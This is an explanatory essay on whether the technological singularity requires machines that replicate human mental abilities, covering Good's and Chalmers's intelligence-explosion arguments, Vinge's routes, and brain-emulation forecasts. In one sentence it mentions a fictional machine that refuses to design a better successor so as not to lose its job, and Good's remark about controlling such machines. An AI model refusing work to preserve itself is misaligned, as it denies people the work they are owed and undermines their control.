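# Does the technological singularity require machines that replicate human mental abilities?

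## The singularity argument and what replicating a mental ability can mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines able to design better machines set off a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes three senses of the term. The loose sense is technological change so fast that its consequences become unpredictable. The very strict sense is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers regards a sense between these two, an intelligence explosion, as the core one. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines creates a more intelligent generation, until the newest are superintelligent, meaning far more capable than the most capable people.

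The singularity is usually described by comparing machines with people, in terms of "human-level" AI and what comes after it. A reader might naturally infer that the singularity requires a machine that does what the human mind does. Whether that inference is sound depends on the argument for the singularity and on the meanings of "replicate" and "require", which are both ambiguous.

### The original argument

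The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument in a few sentences of a long paper that is mostly about memory and meaning in the brain. It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
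3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Therefore there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, as long as it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The move from 3 to 4 skips some steps, which Chalmers fills in. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than any person. The machine is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any they can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to each one after that.

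The definition in step 1 covers all intellectual activities, but steps 3 and 4 need only the ability to design machines. A machine that designed machines better than any engineer but could not follow a joke would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, yet nothing in the argument rules out its designing a better machine. One might reply that these abilities are hard to separate. Good himself thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would need great facility with ordinary language, partly so that an instructor could teach it rapidly, and partly because natural language may well be essential to scientific imagination. But this further claim about what good design requires needs separate support.

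Good also cared little about machines that merely equal people. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. He also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. None was, which counts against his forecast but does not refute any of the argument's four steps.

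### The argument in three premises

Chalmers pulls apart several claims that Good ran together, and he begins with definitions. "AI" means artificial intelligence of human level or greater, where human level is that of an average person. "AI+" means artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument is then:

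1. Before long, absent defeaters, AI will exist.
2. If AI exists, then soon after, absent defeaters, AI+ will exist.
3. If AI+ exists, then soon after, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist.
4. Therefore, before too long, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, "soon after" to mean within decades, and "before too long" to mean roughly the sum of these. Many advocates of the singularity had spoken of decades for the whole process, but he chose looser time frames so that a cautious reader could accept his premises. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a decision to ban the research, and the case in a science fiction story Good mentions, where a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its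 job. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the conclusion would then amount to little more than the claim that a singularity will happen unless it does not.

Chalmers calls the premises the equivalence premise, the extension premise and the amplification premise. He supports the equivalence premise by pointing to the prospect of emulating a human brain and to the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The extension premise depends on AI coming from a method that people can go on improving. Biological reproduction is not such a method, since it produces human-level intelligence every day but nobody knows how to make it produce greater intelligence. The amplification premise rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the capacity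 to design intelligent systems.

The claim that a machine will equal people appears only in the equivalence premise. The other two premises also involve the human level, because the definitions of AI+ and AI++ use the most intelligent human as a point of comparison, but a machine can be compared with a person without resembling one. Even the equivalence premise specifies a level of intelligence without listing abilities. Depending on how intelligence is measured, a machine might reach that level while being much weaker than people at some abilities and much stronger at others.

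This argument depends on the equivalence premise, but it does not follow that the singularity does. Chalmers notes that the path to AI++ need not, in principle, start at the human level. It could start with a system well below that level, provided that the system could improve itself or design better successors, and that they could do the same. He adds that people are the clearest example of a system that can do this, and that it is not obvious that anything less intelligent can. Elsewhere in the paper, he drops the notion of general intelligence and restates the argument for any capacity that can be used to increase itself, with programming ability as his example.

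### Routes that run through people

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did more than anyone else before 2005 to popularize the word "singularity", chiefly through *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. He uses the word a little more loosely than Good, to describe a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". But he insists that superhuman intelligence is its essence, and he expects that intelligence to create still more intelligent entities on ever shorter time scales, so his account also includes an intelligence explosion.

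The essay lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might come about:

- People may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Interfaces between computers and people may become so intimate that one could reasonably consider the users superhumanly intelligent.
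- Biology may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge explains why progress would speed up by appealing only to greater-than-human intelligence and the speed at which it could run through "what if's". His explanation doesn't require the computers to be awake, although the first item describes them that way and so seems to call for an artificial mind, a machine with mental states of its own. The last two items don't require a separate artificial mind. If an implant or interface let a mathematician prove theorems that no unaided person could, the technology would be extending her existing ability, not replicating it.

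Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification and thought it very likely much easier than AI. With people, he wrote, the hardest development problems are already solved, whereas the builders of a pure AI would first have to figure out "what we really are" and then make machines that are all of that. So he did associate the machine route with replicating human beings, and he recommended the human route partly to avoid that difficulty. Good had earlier expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, people and machines would achieve the best intellectual feats in very close partnership. He recalled M. H. A. Newman's 1946 suggestion that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper".

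Chalmers stipulates that a cognitive system with nonbiological parts, such as a brain implant, is artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent enhanced person counts as AI+. He suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best a first stage, because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may impose its own limits. He may be right, but the first entity of greater than human intelligence could still be an enhanced person.

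Vinge was less consistent about this than his list suggests. He wrote that if Roger Penrose or John Searle were right about machines, "we might never see a Singularity", because nobody could automate hardware design and progress in hardware would level off. Penrose holds that no computation can emulate human thought, so his view bears on whether a computer could take over the design work. Searle, however, argues that running a program is not enough for understanding, and a program that understands nothing might still design circuits well. By Vinge's own account, only the first three routes depend much on hardware, so the biological route would remain open even if hardware stopped improving.

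Gizmodo reported a later version of the list with five scenarios. The new one was a world whose embedded microprocessors together amount to a superhuman being. In the notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", but still the most likely future barring a catastrophe.

### What "replicate" can mean

A computer that proves a theorem has plainly replicated a human mental ability in one respect, since mathematicians prove theorems too. Someone who hesitates to say so may have any of three worries.

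One question is which abilities a machine must have. Mathematicians prove theorems, but they also decide which conjectures are worth a year of work, explain results to students, buy groceries and notice when a friend is upset. Good's definition covers every intellectual activity. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) requires an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people in nearly every area, from scientific creativity to wisdom and social skill, so a machine that only proved more theorems than any person who ever lived would not qualify. He also excludes the scientific community, even though it can do things that no individual can, because it is not an intellect and you cannot hold a real-time conversation with it.

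Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, vary in the same way. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper that sorts AI systems into levels, look for performance on most cognitive tasks, but not physical ones, and require the ability to learn new skills. A later group at the same company, Google DeepMind, looks for a fuller match with human cognition. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and propose scoring a system on each against a broad sample of adults, though they allow that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that human-level AI and AGI are different targets because human beings are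 not general intelligences.

Another worry is that the computer may have found its proof by working through millions of formal derivations, where a mathematician would have drawn a picture and remembered a similar problem. This difference matters only if replicating an ability means copying its mechanism rather than matching its performance, in which case the computer has not replicated the mathematician's ability. Morris and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both say explicitly that they consider what a system can do and ignore how it does it. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes the opposing, "process-centric" view that real intelligence must involve human-like cognitive processes, and that a system that gets the same results by another mechanism is only a mimic.

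The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because people use different kinds of means themselves. Good pointed out that many chess ideas that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master, so a machine working by routine might seem imaginative to onlookers, and even to its own programmer. Similarly, a student may need a flash of insight to find a proof that a professor finds with a standard trick, and it is hard to say which of the two a machine would have to copy.

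Replicating a mental ability could also mean replicating the inner life that goes with it. A computer that proves a theorem may or may not understand it, or experience anything while proving it. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open both whether the system is conscious and what it consists of. Morris and colleagues deny that consciousness is a precondition for AGI. For his argument, Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour. Good wondered whether a machine could feel pain, especially one with chemical neurons, but he listed this among the ethical problems that such machines would raise, and it plays no part in the intelligence explosion he describes.

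How a machine works and whether it has an inner life are separate questions, though easy to confuse. Holders of the process-centric view tend to answer them together, since they often want human-like processes for the sake of the consciousness or understanding they think comes with them. A perfect emulation of a mathematician's brain would prove theorems by the brain's own means, but philosophers would still disagree about whether it had a mind. Searle and Ned Block deny that it would have to have one, while Chalmers thinks that in our world it would. Conversely, nothing obvious rules out a conscious machine that works quite unlike a brain. Such a machine would still be a mimic under the definition in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, which depends only on mechanism.

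### What "require" can mean

The word "require" is at least as ambiguous as "replicate". If a mathematician has already published a proof of a theorem and a programmer wants a computer to prove it too, the published proof is excellent evidence that the task is possible. It also offers a practical route, since the programmer can study it and build its main idea into the software. But the computer does not have to follow it, and many theorems have several quite different proofs. Logically, the computer must produce a valid derivation from the axioms. If it doesn't, it has not proved the theorem, however closely its workings resemble the mathematician's.

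Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, observes that the brain is an actual example of a generally intelligent system, and that one obvious idea is to work out how it does what it does. Here the brain is both evidence that general intelligence is possible and a source of designs. He also describes other approaches, including a mathematical one that makes little or no use of biology, one that relies on brute computing power, and whole brain emulation. The existence of brains supports the claim that machines could be intelligent, but it does not show that intelligent machines must be like brains.

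Good's four-step argument does not depend on his views about the brain, though some of his remarks can suggest that it does. Near the start of his paper, he writes that the designers of an ultraintelligent machine will need to better understand the brain, human thinking, or both. This is engineering advice rather than a condition of the argument. He prefers a vast artificial neural network but presents it only as the most likely design, and at the end he allows that the first ultraintelligent machine may not contain one. He declines to guess what later machines will be like, since ultraintelligent machines will design them on principles of their own.

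Chalmers shows how the evidential sense works when a piece of evidence is challenged. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected to his appeal to evolution on the grounds that intelligence may evolve extremely rarely. If so, we were enormously lucky, and our existence does not show that the feat is easy to repeat. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because of this objection and a related worry about complexity. He kept the equivalence premise because one sound argument for it is enough, and he still had the argument from emulation. Another critic, Igor Aleksander, held that designing a greater-than-human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution might reach AI by a route quite different from that of human intelligence.

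Evidence and routes still matter. Someone who believes the equivalence premise only because brains exist and look copyable should believe it less on learning that brains cannot be copied. The singularity does not require any particular route, but if none worked, not even enhancing human beings, there would be no intelligence greater than ours to set off the explosion. An objection to one route therefore counts against the singularity only to the extent that the others also look unpromising.

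The main positions in the dispute differ in how they answer the three questions about replication:

| View | Which abilities? | By what means? | With what inner life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will come from copying the human brain | All of a person's, since the copy would carry them over together | The brain's | Disputed; Chalmers expects a mind to come with the copied structure |
| Matching human performance is enough | Most cognitive tasks, or a set of broad faculties | Any | None needed |
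| Only the abilities that improve AI matter | Those that go into designing better AI | Any | None needed |
| General intelligence needs more than performance | A broad range | Human-like processes or, for some, a body | Understanding, consciousness or both |
| Machines cannot match human abilities | At least one human ability stays out of reach | Something in human thought that no computer, or no machine, has | Writers differ |
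| Machines may be very capable, without a human-level threshold or runaway growth | Many, though "human level" may mark nothing special | Any | Not at issue |

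## Forecasts that rest on copying the human brain

Some of the best-known forecasts of the singularity appeal to the brain, which may be why many people suppose that the singularity requires a replica of the human mind. A forecaster might treat copying the brain as a condition of the singularity, recommend it as one practical route among others, or use the brain only to estimate how powerful a computer must be before it can do what a person does. None of the forecasters discussed here treats copying as a condition. The claim that emulation is the only route to general AI comes from two critics, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who think emulation is impossible.

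### Moravec's yardstick and Kurzweil's route

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match human behaviour, starting with the retina, a part of the brain whose job neuroscientists understand fairly well and robot vision programs can partly do. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimates that a human retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each. A computer would therefore need to run a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec estimated that matching overall human behaviour would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He predicted that home computers would reach that speed before 2030.

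Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second is for very efficient programs that would do the work of about a thousand neurons at a time, not for a copy of the brain. Shared among 100 billion neurons, it comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. The estimate's weak point is its scaling, which assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work per cubic centimetre as the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier estimate that scaled by the number of neurons instead and came out ten times lower. As a check, he offered Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. By his measure, it had 1/30 of human power when playing chess, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. The check gives little support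 because Moravec had no independent way of arriving at Kasparov's 1/30.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the brain to estimate how much computing power machine intelligence would need, and as a model for how to build it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the computing power needed for a functional model of the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020. He did not think computing power alone would be enough. He thought the best way to build machine intelligence was to understand human intelligence first, by scanning the brain in ever finer detail and modelling its regions. He expected this work to yield an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and computers able to pass for people in conversation by 2029. Uploading a particular person would require a more detailed model, running at perhaps 10¹⁹ calculations per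 second, and he thought the technology would exist by 2040.

Kurzweil predicts the singularity for 2045, but he means something looser than Good's intelligence explosion. He describes a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", in which people merge with their machines, mostly through neural implants that take over more and more of their thinking. He expects uploading along the way, but the transformation does not depend on it. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both 2029 and 2045 but gives much more attention to deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks, which owes little to brain scans.

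### Emulation without understanding

The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing collecting data with gaining insight. Linden argued that data about the brain might grow exponentially while insight grows only linearly.

A different plan requires much less understanding of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a roadmap for scanning a particular brain and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In their terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their working hypothesis is that emulating a brain requires knowing its parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but not how the whole produces intelligence. Similarly, a programmer can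 write an emulator for an old games console without understanding any of the games.

The main unknown is how much detail is enough, and the cost depends on it enormously. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power for a human emulation at each level, along with the year when $1 million would buy it if hardware trends continued:

| What the emulation models | Operations per second | Year, on the supercomputer trend | Year, on the ordinary computer trend |
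|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Individual neurons that fire in spikes | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concludes that full human emulations should be possible before mid-century if it is enough to model the electrical activity within each neuron. If computing power per dollar follows the slower trend, meeting that date would take a rich sponsor. The paper estimates that a project with $1 billion for the computer could run such an emulation in 2049, instead of around 2068.

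Sandberg and Bostrom treat emulation as a project in its own right. It appealed to them partly because it had a well-defined goal, while nobody in 2008 had a clear measure of how far away AI was by other methods. Their figures apply to emulation rather than to AI in general, because a program that matched a person by other means might need far less.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers uses the prospect of emulation as evidence. He wants to support his equivalence premise, the claim that human-level AI will exist before long, and he argues as follows:

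1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. Every other organ of the body seems to be one, and he sees no reason to treat the brain differently. For the second step, he claims that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as one likes, and he points to steady progress in understanding biological machines. The third step is nearly true by definition, because an emulation reproduces approximate patterns of human behaviour, and Chalmers counts anything that does so as AI for this argument.

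One can reject any of the three steps. J. R. Lucas rejects the first, arguing from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. A dualist might also reject it, holding that something nonphysical affects what the brain does. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this strong form and thinks people might be able to emulate even a nonphysical influence. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

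Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose deny that a computational machine could ever emulate human cognition, which counts against the second step. But both allow that the brain may be mechanical. Penrose thinks it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and Dreyfus objects to the idea that it follows rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers replies that people might build artificial systems that exploit the same processes, since the singularity argument doesn't require an AI to be a classical computer, or a computer at all. This reply seems right, but in Penrose's case it replaces a program whose resource requirements people can roughly estimate with a device that nobody knows how to start building, which makes "before long" much harder to defend.

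A more practical doubt about the second step is how long it would take. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that just because physical processes can in principle be simulated to any accuracy, it doesn't follow that doing so is feasible. If an emulation had to model individual molecules, it would need 10⁴³ operations per second, and their dates for reaching that speed assume that hardware keeps improving at the same rate for one or two centuries. The second step is therefore plausible only if an emulation needs much less detail.

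In his reply to critics, Chalmers guessed that by 2100 people would be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allowed another century for anything else in the brain that matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates", and he was a little sceptical of the suggestion that emulation might take only decades.

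John Searle and Ned Block object to the third step, arguing that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so he can leave aside whether a copied brain would be conscious.

If the emulation argument succeeds, human-level AI is possible even if every other approach fails. The argument doesn't require anyone to use emulation, because the equivalence premise is also true if people reach human-level AI by another method first.

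### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's other argument for the equivalence premise also starts from the existence of human intelligence, but it involves no copying of the brain:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Engineers have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to produce an intelligent system much faster. They could use artificial evolution, which means varying a population of programs and selecting the best. The process would only have to be enough like the history of life to produce intelligence, without repeating that history.

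Arkady Plotnitsky objected that evolution might be too complex to reproduce in the time available. Chalmers conceded that hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than the brain they produced. But he said he would be surprised if intelligence depended on complexity that people could not match within centuries.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom object that intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, even though it evolved on Earth. Whether intelligence evolves on nearly every planet with life or on only one in a trillion, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did evolve. So we can't tell which is true from the fact that it evolved here.

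Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to one way around the selection effect, the self-indication assumption, which is that we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there are many more intelligent beings, so our existence is evidence that it does. The assumption is controversial, partly because it seems to favour any theory on which the universe is full of observers, even when the other evidence for that theory is poor. He also agreed with Shulman and Bostrom that the selection effect does not undermine the evidence from octopuses. They became fairly intelligent on a separate branch of the evolutionary tree, and we would be here whether they had or not. But octopuses are evidence only about how easily intelligence evolves to their level, and the hard part may be getting from there to human intelligence.

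### From a copy to something more intelligent

Emulating a human brain would produce AI in Chalmers's sense, but the result would be no more intelligent than the person whose brain was copied. To get from there to greater-than-human intelligence, or AI+, Chalmers relies on "extendible" methods, which people can go on improving. If a learning algorithm produced an AI, for example, its designers could improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Emulation is not obviously extendible, because improving an emulation makes it more like the original, and beyond a certain point a closer likeness brings no more intelligence. Chalmers concludes that emulation will not lead to AI+ on its own.

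Chalmers thinks brain emulation could still speed up progress toward greater-than-human intelligence. Emulated people might run on faster hardware, or in large clusters, and look for an extendible method sooner than people with biological brains could. Researchers might also modify the emulations to make them more intelligent, or use them to learn how human thinking works, since it is much easier to experiment on software than on a living brain. An opponent could reply that human brains are at a local peak, with no easy way to get from systems like us to more intelligent ones. Chalmers finds this implausible but does not rule it out. Such a peak would be a more serious obstacle to modifying emulations than to methods that don't start from the human brain.

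Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than its original is not more intelligent for that reason, though it would do a thousand years of thinking in a year. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out what might follow if emulations arrive before any other human-level AI, perhaps in about a century. In his scenario, because software is cheap to copy, emulations of a few hundred very able people come to do almost all the work, typically at about a thousand times human speed, and the economy doubles every month or so.

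Hanson's scenario requires copying brains, but it is not quite the singularity. The growth comes from the number and speed of the workers, and it would happen even if none of them were more intelligent than the best humans. Chalmers places Hanson among the mild sceptics about an intelligence explosion.

### How the estimates have fared

Two reports written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020 again used the brain's computing power as a benchmark. Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain at tasks, given the right software. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. Ajeya Cotra used his work to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

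Cotra also had to estimate the computation needed to train a system, and she compared it with several biological quantities. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second completes about 10²⁴ in its first thirty years, or roughly a billion seconds. Her figure for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history was about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, which drew on experience with training neural networks, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

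Forecasters assume much less when they use the brain only to estimate how much computing power a machine needs than when they expect people to copy it. Copying a brain requires finding out how its neurons connect, how strong each connection is and how the connections change with experience. The estimate requires only a rough idea of how much the brain computes and the assumption that some program using about that much computing power could do what the brain does, perhaps in a completely different way.

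*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the latest field-wide review, estimates that emulating a mouse brain would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second, even with fairly simple model neurons. Moravec thought that about the same computing power would match a human being.

Forecasts that use the brain's computing power as a yardstick are also unreliable. The estimates of that power that Sandberg and Bostrom collected range from 10¹² operations per second, for a calculation based on the retina, to 10²⁸, for one that counts the states of tiny structures inside neurons. Even if a forecast is right about the hardware, researchers may not find the software.

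The hardware forecasts have a mixed record:

- Moravec did well. By 2025, the most powerful graphics card for home computers could do about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second, although it cost about $2,000.
- Kurzweil was too optimistic about prices. In 2020, $1,000 of consumer hardware fell short of his 10¹⁶ by a factor of more than a hundred in ordinary arithmetic.
- Of Sandberg and Bostrom's two trends, the slower did much better. It implied that $1 billion would buy 10¹⁸ operations per second in about 2023, and the American supercomputer Frontier reached that speed in 2022 for about $600 million. The faster trend had implied 2008.

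The forecast that depended most on copying the brain has done worst. Kurzweil expected brain scans to produce an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and they have not. His 2029 date can still turn out right, but without copying the brain. Cotra's date is also still in the future, and in 2022 she moved her median earlier, to about 2040, because AI was progressing faster than she had expected.

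### Where emulation stands

Emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity and a working model that fits both. Mapping has gone furthest. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* a complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many, and Januszewski and Jain say that modelling a human brain "remains out of reach". Researchers are now working on maps of whole zebrafish larvae and part of a mouse brain.

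Researchers have mapped only small samples of mammalian brains. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 120,000 neurons, most of which still need checking. They also describe a similar volume of human cortex with about 16,000 neurons, of which people had fully checked 104. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first map of a nematode worm to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

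Much of the cost of mapping a brain has been human checking. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the automated tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging, so this obstacle may shrink quickly.

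Recording brain activity is harder to scale up than mapping brain structure. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with enough precision to pick out single neurons and single spikes. Researchers have covered about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's nervous system, but usually too slowly to catch individual spikes, and for hours at most. They can map a preserved brain over years, but they must record activity while the brain is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to rule out complete recordings of mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. Researchers would then have to infer what neurons do from how they look and what molecules they contain, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

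Brain models reflect these gaps. Models of worms reproduce specific behaviours in a simulated body, and models of the fly's whole brain predict how its circuits respond during feeding and grooming. Some teams have run simulations at nearly the scale of the human brain, but these use simplified neurons and test whether the hardware can handle the computation. They do not reproduce any person's wiring, since nobody has mapped a human brain.

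In 2026 the startup Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the claim as it first circulated. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a combination of existing models, in which about 140,000 simplified neurons, wired according to a map of a fly's brain, exchange signals with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. A fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but the model uses only a handful of them to steer the body. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then produce the leg movements. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, and learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.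 The brain model therefore determines roughly when the fly turns or grooms, but much of what looks lifelike in the video comes from elsewhere. The 2008 roadmap defines an emulation as having all the relevant properties of the original and a simulation as having only some of them, so by its definitions the virtual fly is a simulation.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate, and they expected computing power and money for scanning facilities to limit large-scale work. According to the key findings of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the main bottleneck is now data rather than computing power. These findings also suggest that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons are possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. Nobody yet knows which biological details such an emulation must include,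 and emulating small animals is the obvious way to find out.

According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, a simulation of the human brain is probably a few decades away. Some researchers are trying to build one sooner. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and notes doubts about whether it is feasible or would be useful. Such a model might also learn to predict brain data without reproducing the causes behind it, which would make it a simulation.

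### The route the laboratories took

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The leading AI laboratories instead train large artificial neural networks, first to predict text and other data, and then, using rewards, to produce successful answers and actions. This is machine learning, one of the methods Chalmers expected to be extendible. Such networks took their name and some early ideas from the brain, but nobody builds them from a brain scan. A summary published with the 2025 review, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, calls modern AI architectures fundamentally different despite the similar terminology.

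Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary, which could imitate her style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, the model would probably invent something, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. This difference is decisive for anyone who hopes to preserve that person, but it matters much less to an intelligence explosion, since a machine can design better AI without anybody's childhood memories. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect the diary model to fail in unfamiliar situations, because it has not captured the causes behind the text. Such failures would matter to an intelligence explosion, since research is full of unfamiliar situations. But a diary is a tiny sample of one person's output, so the diary model's limits are weak evidence about models that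 learn from the writing of millions of people and from practice at solving problems.

In 2008, emulation seemed to have the clearer path. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* asks instead whether emulations could arrive in time to make the development of superintelligence safer, for instance by supplying large numbers of trusted human thinkers. In this framing, superintelligence comes from some other method, and the copied brains help people deal with it.

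## The view that matching human performance is enough

A neural network trained on text and rewards may not think as people do, but on one common view this makes no difference to the singularity. If a machine designs a faster computer chip, engineers can build the chip and run the next machine on it, even if the designer understood nothing and worked unlike a brain. An intelligence explosion would be a long series of such designs, each depending only on what the previous machine produced. On this view, the singularity requires machines that match and then exceed human performance, whether or not they have minds.

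This view holds that only performance matters at each of the three steps in Chalmers's argument. Matching human performance is not enough by itself, because it satisfies only the first of his three premises, and someone must still find a way to improve on the machine.

### Performance in place of thought

Alan Turing took a similar approach in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with the question of whether a machine could fool a judge in an imitation game. The judge exchanges typed messages with a person and the machine, and tries to tell which is which. People usually describe the game as a test of intelligence, though the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in the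 paper after the title.

Machines now do well at the imitation game. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports a test from March 2025 in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. No intelligence explosion followed, and there was no reason to expect one, since chatting like a person and designing better AI are different skills. The game is also too demanding in one respect, because a machine might be an excellent engineer and still lose if it didn't imitate human limitations. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, report the common criticism that the game tests humanness, since a machine has to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic.

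Chalmers, like Turing, measures intelligence by behaviour, but he does not require a machine to imitate a human. His measure counts only a system's physical outputs as behaviour, but it also covers the system's dispositions, or what it would do in situations it has not yet met. Dispositions matter here because a machine that has only answered exam questions would have to do something new to design its successor.

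Chalmers claims that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent". He doesn't claim that intelligence is nothing more than behaviour, so he isn't dismissing Searle's and Block's doubts about machine minds by definition. Someone who wants to reserve the word "intelligent" for something other than behaviour can restate his conclusion without it.

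Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also depends on performance, and human beings appear in it only as the standard to beat.

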